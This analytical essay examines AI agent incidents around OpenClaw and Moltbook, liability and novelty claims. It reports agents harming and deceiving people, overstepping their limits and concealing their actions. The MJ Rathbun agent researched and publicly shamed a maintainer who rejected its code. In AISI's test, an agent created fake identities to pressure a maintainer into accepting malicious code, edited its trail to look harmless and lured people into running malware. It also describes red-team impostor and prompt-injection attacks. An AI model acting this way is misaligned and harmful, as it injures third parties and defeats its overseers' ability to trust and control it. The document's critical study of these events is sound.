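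Contact between agents was more useful when Shapira separately asked two of them, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After reading Mira's summary on Discord, Doug warned Mira that Shapira was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira replied that it would stop complying. The researchers found no lasting note of this in Mira's memory files, so the decision may not have carried over to later conversations.

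### What the experiment can support

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that attacks are possible, and one successful attack is enough to prove that. They did not estimate how often agents fail or record every failed attempt, so the ratio of eleven cases to five can't be used to estimate the odds. The study also can't be used to rank the two models. Ash features in most of the worst cases, but attackers may also have given it the most attention.

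The set-up was riskier than OpenClaw's developers recommend. They advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's messaging channels, and the experiment gave 20 researchers that access. The set-up was safer than many real installations in another respect, because the agents ran on separate machines with no access to their owners' personal files.

People started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw's heartbeat and scheduled tasks would have let the agents work alone, but the agents rarely did so and kept asking for detailed instructions. Scheduled tasks also failed frequently until an upgrade on 10 February. Even an instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to get right, because the agent kept answering the same messages.

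The researchers themselves once misjudged the agents' independence. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. A person had actually been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. The hour-long loop in the table was a later attempt to reproduce this.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. A maintainer decides which changes go into a program. He told his story in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) and three follow-up posts.

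In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make Matplotlib faster. Willison noticed that its GitHub profile displayed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, a common sign of OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepts new code only if a person understands it and takes part. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than the work itself would have taken him.

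The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched the web for personal information about Shambaugh and gone through his earlier contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. In the post, it mixed real details with invented ones, accused him of prejudice and said he was trying to "protect his little fiefdom". It posted a link on GitHub and later published an apology, but left the original post online.

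About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to its post without his account. This is an informal count by the post's target, but it does show that the post persuaded some readers. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotes falsely attributed to Shambaugh. It admitted that an AI tool had made them up and withdrew the article.

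The agent did not get its code into Matplotlib. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making. Shambaugh relates the episode to blackmail, but the agent never offered to keep quiet in return for anything, so public shaming is a better description.

### What the operator said

The agent's owner, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, eventually came forward anonymously in a statement reproduced on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own scheduled tasks and blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said their only response to the first complaints was to tell the agent "you should act more professional".

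The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also contained the line "Don't be an asshole". The published version had no instruction to attack critics, but OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh gave his own odds for how the attack came about.

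| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wrote and published it without direction | 75% | Fast research and writing, AI-like style, continuous activity for 59 hours |
| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | An anonymous statement, six days of silence, no logs of private messages |
| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and Ning Li's estimate of human involvement on Moltbook |

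The Shamblog reports that the agent was active at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. This activity is good evidence against the last explanation, but the record can't show whether the agent acted alone or received a single instruction from its operator during the eighth hour. Li's estimate adds little because it depends on irregular posting, which has many innocent causes.

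Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters to the rest of us whether a person ordered the attack. If someone did, one harasser can now run a hundred such agents, and if nobody did, careless owners can cause the same harm by accident. He is right about the danger to potential victims, but the answer matters for blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent. It also affects the remedy, because requiring the owner's approval before publication would stop an accidental attack but not a deliberate one.

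J. Nathan Matias (2026) expects both accidental and deliberate harassment by agents to become more common, and in November 2026 asked online whether anyone was collecting examples. Without such a collection, Shambaugh's case shows that such an attack can happen, but not how often it does.

### Fake accounts in a government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw an agent pressure another maintainer in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were running agents on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block help with hacking to measure the models' full abilities.

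On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent had researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

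The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. It had given the agent the internet access it used, so the agent had not escaped from its sandbox.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Unsanctioned acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
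| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. The nine runs therefore don't reliably show how often an agent would start behaving like this without such help.

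Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope, which probably encouraged extreme methods. But agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not forbidden them to contact people, because it had not thought that necessary.

The agent might have treated the maintainer as part of the simulation. AISI reported mixed evidence on this and said it could not yet be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

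Anthropic has reported four other incidents, in which Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it had no internet access but was connected by mistake. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access and found no others as serious. That suggests such incidents are rare in testing, though in many of those transcripts the model may have had no reason to attack anyone.

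### How much of the harm needed other agents

None of the main cases needed a forum reserved for bots.

| Case | Tools that did the damage | Part played by other agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ash's mailbox | Command line | None |
| The impostor | File access | None |
| The constitution | Email, Discord controls, memory file | Targets of the emails, and a possible route for spreading the rules |
| Shambaugh | Web search, GitHub, a blog | None known |
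| AISI's test | Open internet, GitHub | Later runs reused what earlier ones had left behind |

In the earlier comparison between shared spaces and tools, most of this harm falls under lone agents with tools. According to its operator, MJ Rathbun spent some time on Moltbook before the attack, and it may have picked up some of its combative manner there. Shambaugh asked for earlier versions of the personality file, which could help test this. Even if Moltbook influenced it, the agent still needed its blog and GitHub account to publish the attack and bring it to Shambaugh's attention.

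Bots can damage someone's reputation without any tools. The bots of r/SubredditSimulator, which had none, posted abuse about Reddit's chief executive. The AI agent MJ Rathbun had tools that let it target a private individual over something he had done, research him and publish a plausible case against him within hours.

AISI's test included no forum for agents, but they still influenced one another by using GitHub as a shared record, much as OpenAI's agents had done with the German wikis. Closing Moltbook would not prevent this, because agents that can write to a public website can leave messages there for one another.

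### Competing answers on liability

Shapira and colleagues list who might be at fault for Ash's broken mailbox: the non-owner who asked for the reset, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software, and the model provider. They also ask about the agent itself, though they use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and they don't settle who was responsible.

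Shambaugh wants operators to be liable for their agents. An operator chooses the agent's tools, can require approval before it publishes anything and can switch it off. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account objected that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. That is wrong about this operator, who could have taken away the agent's accounts or shut it down on the day of the attack but left it running for six more days.

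Holding the owner liable makes less sense in Ash's case, because its owner, Chris, was the victim. Someone who tricks an agent into doing harm seems more to blame than its owner. But an owner who leaves an agent open to strangers may share the blame if it harms someone else. Blaming a non-owner doesn't help when nobody tricked the agent. Shambaugh was the only non-owner known to have provoked MJ Rathbun, and he had only declined its code.

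Legal scholars cited by Shapira and colleagues propose two ways to hold the companies that develop AI products liable. One is product liability, under which a company pays for harm that a defective design causes. A victim might argue that software is defective if it lets an agent publish accusations without approval. The developers could answer that they had warned owners about the risks, but a warning to the owner does not protect a stranger like Shambaugh.

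The other route is unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits that a company made unfairly at someone else's expense. This might work against a company that sells access to a model, but a free program such as OpenClaw makes little profit to take. In either case, the victim also has to identify the right company. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, and no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

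AISI's test further complicates the case against model providers. Anthropic trained the model that deceived people, but AISI opened the internet connection, ran the model without its usual filters and wrote the faulty prompt. AISI accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour.

For an attack like the one on Shambaugh, owner liability is the most convincing starting point, because the owner could easily have prevented the harm by reading the post before the agent published it. Liability would also give owners a reason to put up with approving risky actions. But a victim can't sue an owner nobody can identify. Shambaugh therefore also wants rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce this.

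### Standards for identity and authorization

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on this problem. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which NIST published on 17 February 2026, sets out plans to support industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorization by 2 April, and planned to hold discussions about particular industries afterward.

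NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the planned guidelines as voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator. The guidelines do not themselves make anyone liable, but they could matter in court if judges treat them as a measure of reasonable care.

Identifying which agent is acting and for whom is a separate problem from authorization, which determines what the agent may do. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the proposed NIST project would study logs that trace each action to a particular agent and to the person who gave it permission. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person grant a program limited access to an account. For example, an owner can already let an agent read a calendar but not change it.

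Limited permissions would help the niece, whose agent needs to send one message and doesn't need to read the rest of her mail. A reliable way to check who is giving an order could have stopped the impostor from taking over Ash. Neither measure would stop prompt injection completely. An agent with a valid identity and permission to send email can still follow a malicious instruction in a message, and the log would record only that an authorised agent sent the reply.

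Traceability also depends on where agents act. Moltbook asks owners to claim their agents, but most registered agents remain unclaimed. MJ Rathbun's operator could have ignored a voluntary standard, and the agent in AISI's test created accounts for invented people. A platform could shut out both by requiring proof of who is behind every account, but people with good reasons to stay anonymous would then have to identify themselves too.

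## Novelty: how to judge a claim that something new has happened

Bots had insulted people before MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, but it was new for a bot to research a private person. Many arguments about Moltbook confuse different claims of novelty, because "new" can mean at least five things.

| What is supposed to be new | Evidence it needs | How strong the case is for Moltbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
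| Behaviour | No earlier system did the same | Weak. Bots had already threatened humanity, promoted a joke religion and drifted into spiritual talk |
| Mechanism | A cause that earlier systems lacked | Fair. A timer brings agents with private data to a forum full of strangers' posts |
| Scale | A count of comparable systems | Mixed. It depends on whether one counts accounts, active agents or agents with tools |
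| Consequence | A change outside the forum that earlier systems could not have caused | Possible, but few known cases needed the forum |
| Visibility | The public saw something that only specialists had seen | Strong |

### What commentators meant by "new"

Andrej Karpathy's praise helped make Moltbook famous. On 30 January he called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, according to Axios' *No humans needed* (2026). A takeoff is a sudden, self-reinforcing jump in AI's abilities. He later described the site as "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software, according to Futurism. He had run his own agent on an isolated system and was still scared.

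Karpathy changed his tone but kept his main claim. About 150,000 agents, each with its own data, tools and instructions, were sharing one lasting written record, and he said nobody had seen that many connected in this way. He contrasted people who look at the current point with people who look at the current slope, meaning how fast things are changing. The quality of the posts in February can't support or refute a claim about the slope, because it describes only a single point.

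The number of agents is less impressive than it sounds. Chirper had about 70,000 bots when researchers studied it, and Li (2026) found posts or comments from only 55,932 Moltbook agents in the first two weeks. Karpathy's claim is stronger if it covers only agents with tools, but the published totals don't show how many agents had them.

Clark (2026), in *Into the mist*, compared Moltbook to a demonstration by the Wright brothers. He called it the first "agent ecology" to combine large scale with the messiness of the real world, and said most earlier demonstrations had involved tens or perhaps hundreds of agents. He left out Chirper, but its bots had no access to anyone's computer, so his claim that Moltbook was the first to combine the two still holds.

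In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, Simon Willison recalls that *The New York Times* planned to describe him as "intrigued" by the bots' science-fiction talk. He suggested "entertained" instead, because he had seen the same thing in earlier projects. He told the newspaper that most of the content was "complete slop", but he also saw evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months.

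Willison had found some posts useful. In his first article, he picked out one by an agent that said its output went wrong whenever it tried to explain how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked, apparently because of Anthropic's content filter. The agent invited others to try the same question, so a reader could check the claim. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also judges the text separately from the tools. It found the posts little different from what language models had written since GPT-3, released in 2020, but considered the agents "immensely useful".

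Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* called Moltbook "AI theater". According to Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), his article concluded that the site showed how far AI still was from being general-purpose and fully autonomous. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a forum full of clichés is a poor measure of what the same models can do when given work. The best of them could already complete four-hour programming tasks about half the time.

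The harshest verdict came from the newsletter *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026), in *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, wrote that everything about the site was hype, for four main reasons:

- One person can register many agents, and people can pose as agents, so the membership figures mislead.
- Agents are not a new technology. They are language models whose output can start other programs.
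- A model that learned from Reddit will naturally produce Reddit-style replies when it receives Reddit-style text.
- Readers see emergence in the conversations because they expect to find it.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these commentators disagree about who wrote the posts. Clark described the conversation as "derived from and driven by AI agents, rather than people". Schneier quotes the opposite view from Heaven's article, that even posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy". In *Welcome to Moltbook*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that most of the forum was real, but that posts were more likely to be fake the more widely they spread.

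Mowshowitz's view can explain why honest observers reached opposite conclusions. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts are fake. If 2% of the fakes go viral but only one in 10,000 of the genuine posts does, the viral posts will include 20 fakes and about ten genuine ones. Someone who checks only screenshots of viral posts will find that about two-thirds are fake, although 99% of all posts are genuine.

They also disagree about whether the agents were working together. Clark presented Moltbook as a sign of agents collaborating at scale. Vijoy Pandey of Cisco's Outshift division told *MIT Technology Review* that "the chatter is mostly meaningless". Later measurements showed that agents rarely answered one another, which supports Pandey on this point.

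Clark agrees with Muldowney and colleagues more than their tone suggests, since both describe an agent as a language model with access to a computer. They object that this part is old, while Clark claims that the combination is new. Engines and wings existed before the Wright brothers flew, so a combination can be new even when its parts are old. But Clark would still have to show that the combination does something the parts could not do separately.

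"Emergence" causes similar confusion. Muldowney and colleagues define it as a property that a system's components and inner workings cannot explain. By that definition, the spread of "R4" among the agents on the German wikis would not count as emergence, because copying explains it. It does count if emergence means a pattern that arises from interaction and nobody wrote into the instructions.

They also cite research showing that apparent emergence can come from the choice of measurement. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and its accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%. If the test gives credit only when all ten digits are right, the score rises from 11% to 60%, and a steady improvement looks like a sudden new ability. This is a good reason to be careful about claims that a single model has suddenly learned something. It has less bearing on Moltbook, where the question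 is whether agents change one another's behaviour.

Several of the people in this debate had commercial interests. Clark co-founded a company whose models ran many of the agents. Heaven quoted a sceptic, Cobus Greyling, whose employer sells agent systems to businesses and would benefit if customers believed that people remained in control.

### Six checks

An observer can test most claims about Moltbook with six questions, roughly in order of how easy they are to answer.

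1. **Does the post exist?** The observer should look for it on the forum, because anyone can edit a screenshot. The events in the post may also be invented. Mowshowitz quotes an owner whose agent posted about a conversation with him that had never taken place.
2. **Who prompted it?** The best evidence is the owner's instructions and the agent's log. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found Moltbook's exposed database, says in The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that authorship is "close to impossible to measure" from outside.
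3. **Did earlier systems do the same?** The search should include research projects that few people saw. Kahn points to WW, a 2021 Facebook project that filled a copy of the social network with bots to predict how users would react to changes in its recommendations.
4. **How common is it?** The observer should divide the number of cases by all posts or agents, including those that nobody shared.
5. **Did anything change outside the forum?** The evidence should be something the agent did not write, such as a payment record or another company's server log.
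6. **Can another observer reproduce it?** One successful attempt shows that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens takes many.

On the second question, Scott Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that he searched X for the prompts owners had used and found only four, most of them some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". He warned that people with more specific prompts might be less willing to admit to them.

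A post that fails the first two checks is not evidence about what agents do by themselves. It may still have consequences, because a hoax can persuade someone to buy a cryptocurrency.

### The post Karpathy shared

Karpathy's screenshots showed a post with a complaint that agents "perform for a public audience" whenever they coordinate, and a request for private spaces. Accounts of the post's origin conflict. *Business Today* repeats *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that a person posing as a bot wrote it, while *Platformer* says the screenshots were fake.

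Mowshowitz reproduces a reply to Karpathy from Eudaemon_0, the account that campaigned for encrypted messages. The writer claims to be the agent behind the post, says its owner can read everything it writes, and describes working with him "every step of the way". A person posing as Eudaemon_0 could also have written the reply, so it doesn't prove that an agent wrote the post. Even if the reply is true, the post was a joint effort with an owner who had a messaging app to promote, which makes it poor evidence that agents wanted to hide from people.

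The other checks also count against the claim that this behaviour was new. Facebook's negotiating bots drifted away from ordinary English in 2017, and the press reacted with the same alarm. Kahn also notes that people on Reddit often ask to continue a conversation in private messages, and language models learned from Reddit. The app was already the owner's project, so the post didn't lead to it. The post's clearest effect was on people, because Karpathy had 1.9 million followers on X.

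The most useful check is to try to reproduce the behaviour. A researcher could show the same Moltbook feed to 100 new agents, tell them only to take part, and count how many ask for private channels. If 20 do, the behaviour is real even if a person staged the famous example.

### The strike planned for 1 March

An agent called ClaudeAlliance proposed the strike, in which agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours. DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd offered to join. Alexander reports that an accidental outage encouraged all three by showing that a stoppage was at least possible.

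The plan therefore existed, but its origin is unclear. DialecticalBot was trying to start a Marxist movement among AIs, and an owner may have given it that role. Alexander points out that if an owner says "organize an agent strike", the agent is only carrying out an order. The plan was also rare, since three agents are about one in 19,000 of those Li observed in the first two weeks.

lambpetros, in *The Moltbook Phenomenon*, lists a labour strike among the things that Moltbook's agents had done before Meta bought the site. A plan with three supporters is not enough to establish that. Model companies' usage figures could reveal a large strike, but three agents that changed models for a day would be invisible in them. Only the owners' logs could settle whether those three took part.

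Daily posts on Moltbook halved after 1 March, but this is weak evidence that the strike succeeded. Moltbook had redesigned its heartbeat checklist at that time, and the strikers had planned to change models for one day, not to stop posting.

### The claim that agents spread malware among themselves

On 7 February, Tick's *First Contact* (2026) announced that a social network of 770,000 agents "got prompt-wormed, hacked, and breached". The breach happened, but 770,000 is the number of members, and a reader could easily mistake it for the number of infected agents.

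The claim about malware combines three others, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| People publish malware for agents to install | Strong. Audits found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub |
| Agents install it | They can, but the audits don't show how often it happened |
| Agents pass it to other agents without further help from people | Researchers achieved this with AgentWorm on private networks |

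The idea of a worm that spreads through social networks or between AI agents was not new in 2026, as Koobface and Morris II show. The closest thing observed on Moltbook so far is the republishing of Zenity Labs' harmless posts.

There is good evidence that agents *can* spread malware to one another, but more is needed to show that they *now do so* on Moltbook. An investigator could look for the same planted instruction in the memory files of agents with unrelated owners, then check whether the agents saved it in the order they read one another's posts. This would distinguish a worm from many agents installing the same bad skill from ClawHub.

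### False publicity and real risks

People can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real risk because its publicity was false. Business Today quotes Gaurav Sen, the chief executive of InterviewReady, who called Moltbook "a phishing website dressed up in AI hype". He dismissed it because people had written the posts about taking over humanity and had made the malware among its most popular downloads. But the malware is a reason to take the site seriously, because malware can steal an owner's passwords whether a person or an AI wrote it.

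Probability theory gives a simple way to decide how much a hoax should change someone's mind:

odds of the risk after the hoax = odds before × (chance of a hoax if the risk is real ÷ chance of a hoax if it is not)

Marketers had a reason to fake dramatic posts whether or not OpenClaw was secure. The hoaxes were therefore about equally likely in either case, so they are almost no evidence about its security. They do matter to someone who believed in an uprising because of the screenshots. That person should return to the odds that seemed reasonable before seeing them.

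Dhruv Batra, who worked on Facebook's negotiating bots, avoided both mistakes. He thought people were reading intentions into behaviour that had ordinary explanations. But he told Kahn that he would not put OpenClaw on any personal device, and called it "a security nightmare". Kahn agrees that bots with tools could do real damage even if they were only imitating plotters.

The fact that people were behind much of what happened isn't reassuring either. Janjeva, Ashurst and Hennessy (2026) argue in *Agentic AI in the Wild* that users amplify the risks of software like OpenClaw, sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident. An owner who tells an agent to "go viral" may be joking, but she has still sent it to a place where strangers can plant instructions. Kantrowitz (2026) accepts in *MoltBook Is A Warning* that the agents were mostly role-playing, and asks what will happen when they are not.

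Mowshowitz defends the faked examples by arguing that even if someone staged a particular incident, similar things happen elsewhere without staging. One owner said that he had told his agent to save the environment, and that it sent out a flood of messages and locked him out until he unplugged the computer. Mowshowitz guessed that the owner had engineered much of this, but said it could have happened by accident. That may be so, but if every hoax can stand for some unknown genuine case, no hoax can count against the claim. The argument works only where someone can name the genuine case, as with the two copies of Claude that drifted into spiritual talk.

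Repeated hoaxes may also make people ignore real warnings. Schneier endorses a prediction by Juergen Nittner II that AI-generated content will become so easy to make and so hard to detect that people will stop believing anything online. In September 2026, Nittner reported on Schneier's blog that his feeds were filling with such material. This is one person's impression, and he has an interest in his prediction coming true.

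Willison worries about a different kind of complacency, which he calls the normalization of deviance. People take a risk, nothing bad happens, and they take a bigger one. In January he picked OpenClaw and similar software as the most likely cause of a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. He gave no date, so a month without a disaster can't prove him wrong.

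### How the early forecasts turned out

At a Cisco conference in early February 2026, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not. Platformer also doubted that Moltbook would last, but expected the same dynamics to return elsewhere as agents improved.

Moltbook lasted longer than a typical fad, but posting slowed. *Form Without Function* counted about 1.3 million posts up to 9 March, or roughly 31,000 a day. Garcia and colleagues counted nearly 4.2 million up to 6 October, which implies about 14,000 a day after 9 March. The comparison is approximate because the two teams collected their data separately. The redesigned checklist had halved daily posts at the start of March, so the decline doesn't show that owners lost interest.

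Altman was right about OpenClaw, which reached version 2.0 in August. He may not have been a neutral forecaster, because OpenClaw's creator announced 11 days after the forecast that he was joining OpenAI. Platformer's expectation has also held up well. In June, agents coordinated on the German wikis, and in July, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test reused accounts that earlier agents had left on GitHub.

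Clark's forecasts are harder to score because he wrote them as questions, then added that "all of this" would happen unusually quickly.

| What Clark asked about | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Agents trade with one another in cryptocurrency | In the first week, one agent seems to have earned a dollar from another for a review |
| People pay agents to do tasks | A marketplace called ClawTasks appeared within days |
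| Agents pay people to do tasks | An early attempt attracted nobody, but a later bounty offered $50 for a dinner date |
| Someone uses the forum to train new models | Outsiders can't easily check, because companies rarely publish their training data |
| Agents use a shared record to influence newcomers and coordinate | Agents did this on the German wikis and GitHub |
| Models that anyone can download become good enough to run such agents | This had already happened |

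Clark's own essay contains evidence for the last answer. It mentions a popular post about switching from Claude to Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download.

The dinner-date bounty shows why a forecast needs a threshold. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to February 23, 2026* (2026) reports that an agent called Larry the Claw offered the bounty for a date with its "lonely human". This could be the beginning of an economy in which agents hire people, or it could be an owner's joke. Clark didn't say how many bounties, or how much money, would make his forecast true.

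Platformer's summary also turned one of Clark's questions into a prediction that agents would coordinate their posts to influence the training of future models. Clark had asked about training and coordination separately, and the newcomers he had in mind were agents visiting the forum for the first time.

### Whether longer tasks changed the forum

Alexander's forecast is the easiest to connect to a cause. He thought projects on Moltbook fizzled because the models could sustain only about four hours' work, and he expected the forum to become more real as that limit rose. But he thought it more likely that an AI company would get scared and cut off OpenClaw's access to its models, or retrain them not to play such games. No such move ended Moltbook, and agents were still posting there in October.

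The limit did rise, about as fast as his doubling rate implied. If short time horizons had been the main obstacle, we would expect the agents' conversations to have developed too. But even long threads were shallow in Garcia and colleagues' data, where more than two-thirds of the posts date from after 9 March. Votes also still rose more slowly than comments.

This evidence is limited. The figures combine all eight months, so they could hide some improvement towards the end. Owners also choose which model to use, and many may prefer a cheap one to the strongest available. Even a model that can work all day has little chance to do so on a heartbeat visit, when it is instructed to read a few posts and leave a comment.

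The wiki agents provide stronger evidence against Alexander's explanation. They built up a shared store of answers even though their test runs were short and they had no memory from one run to the next. Each agent could finish its own contribution quickly, and the wiki preserved it for the next one. The agents also had a use for one another's answers, whereas an agent on Moltbook had nothing obvious to gain by going on strike.

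Alexander was discussing whether agents continue what they start, and depth of conversation is only a rough measure of that. A more direct test would count how many of the projects agents announced in February, and how many of those they announced in the autumn, still had agents working on them a month later. Researchers would also need to record which model each agent used and whether its owner had told it to continue.
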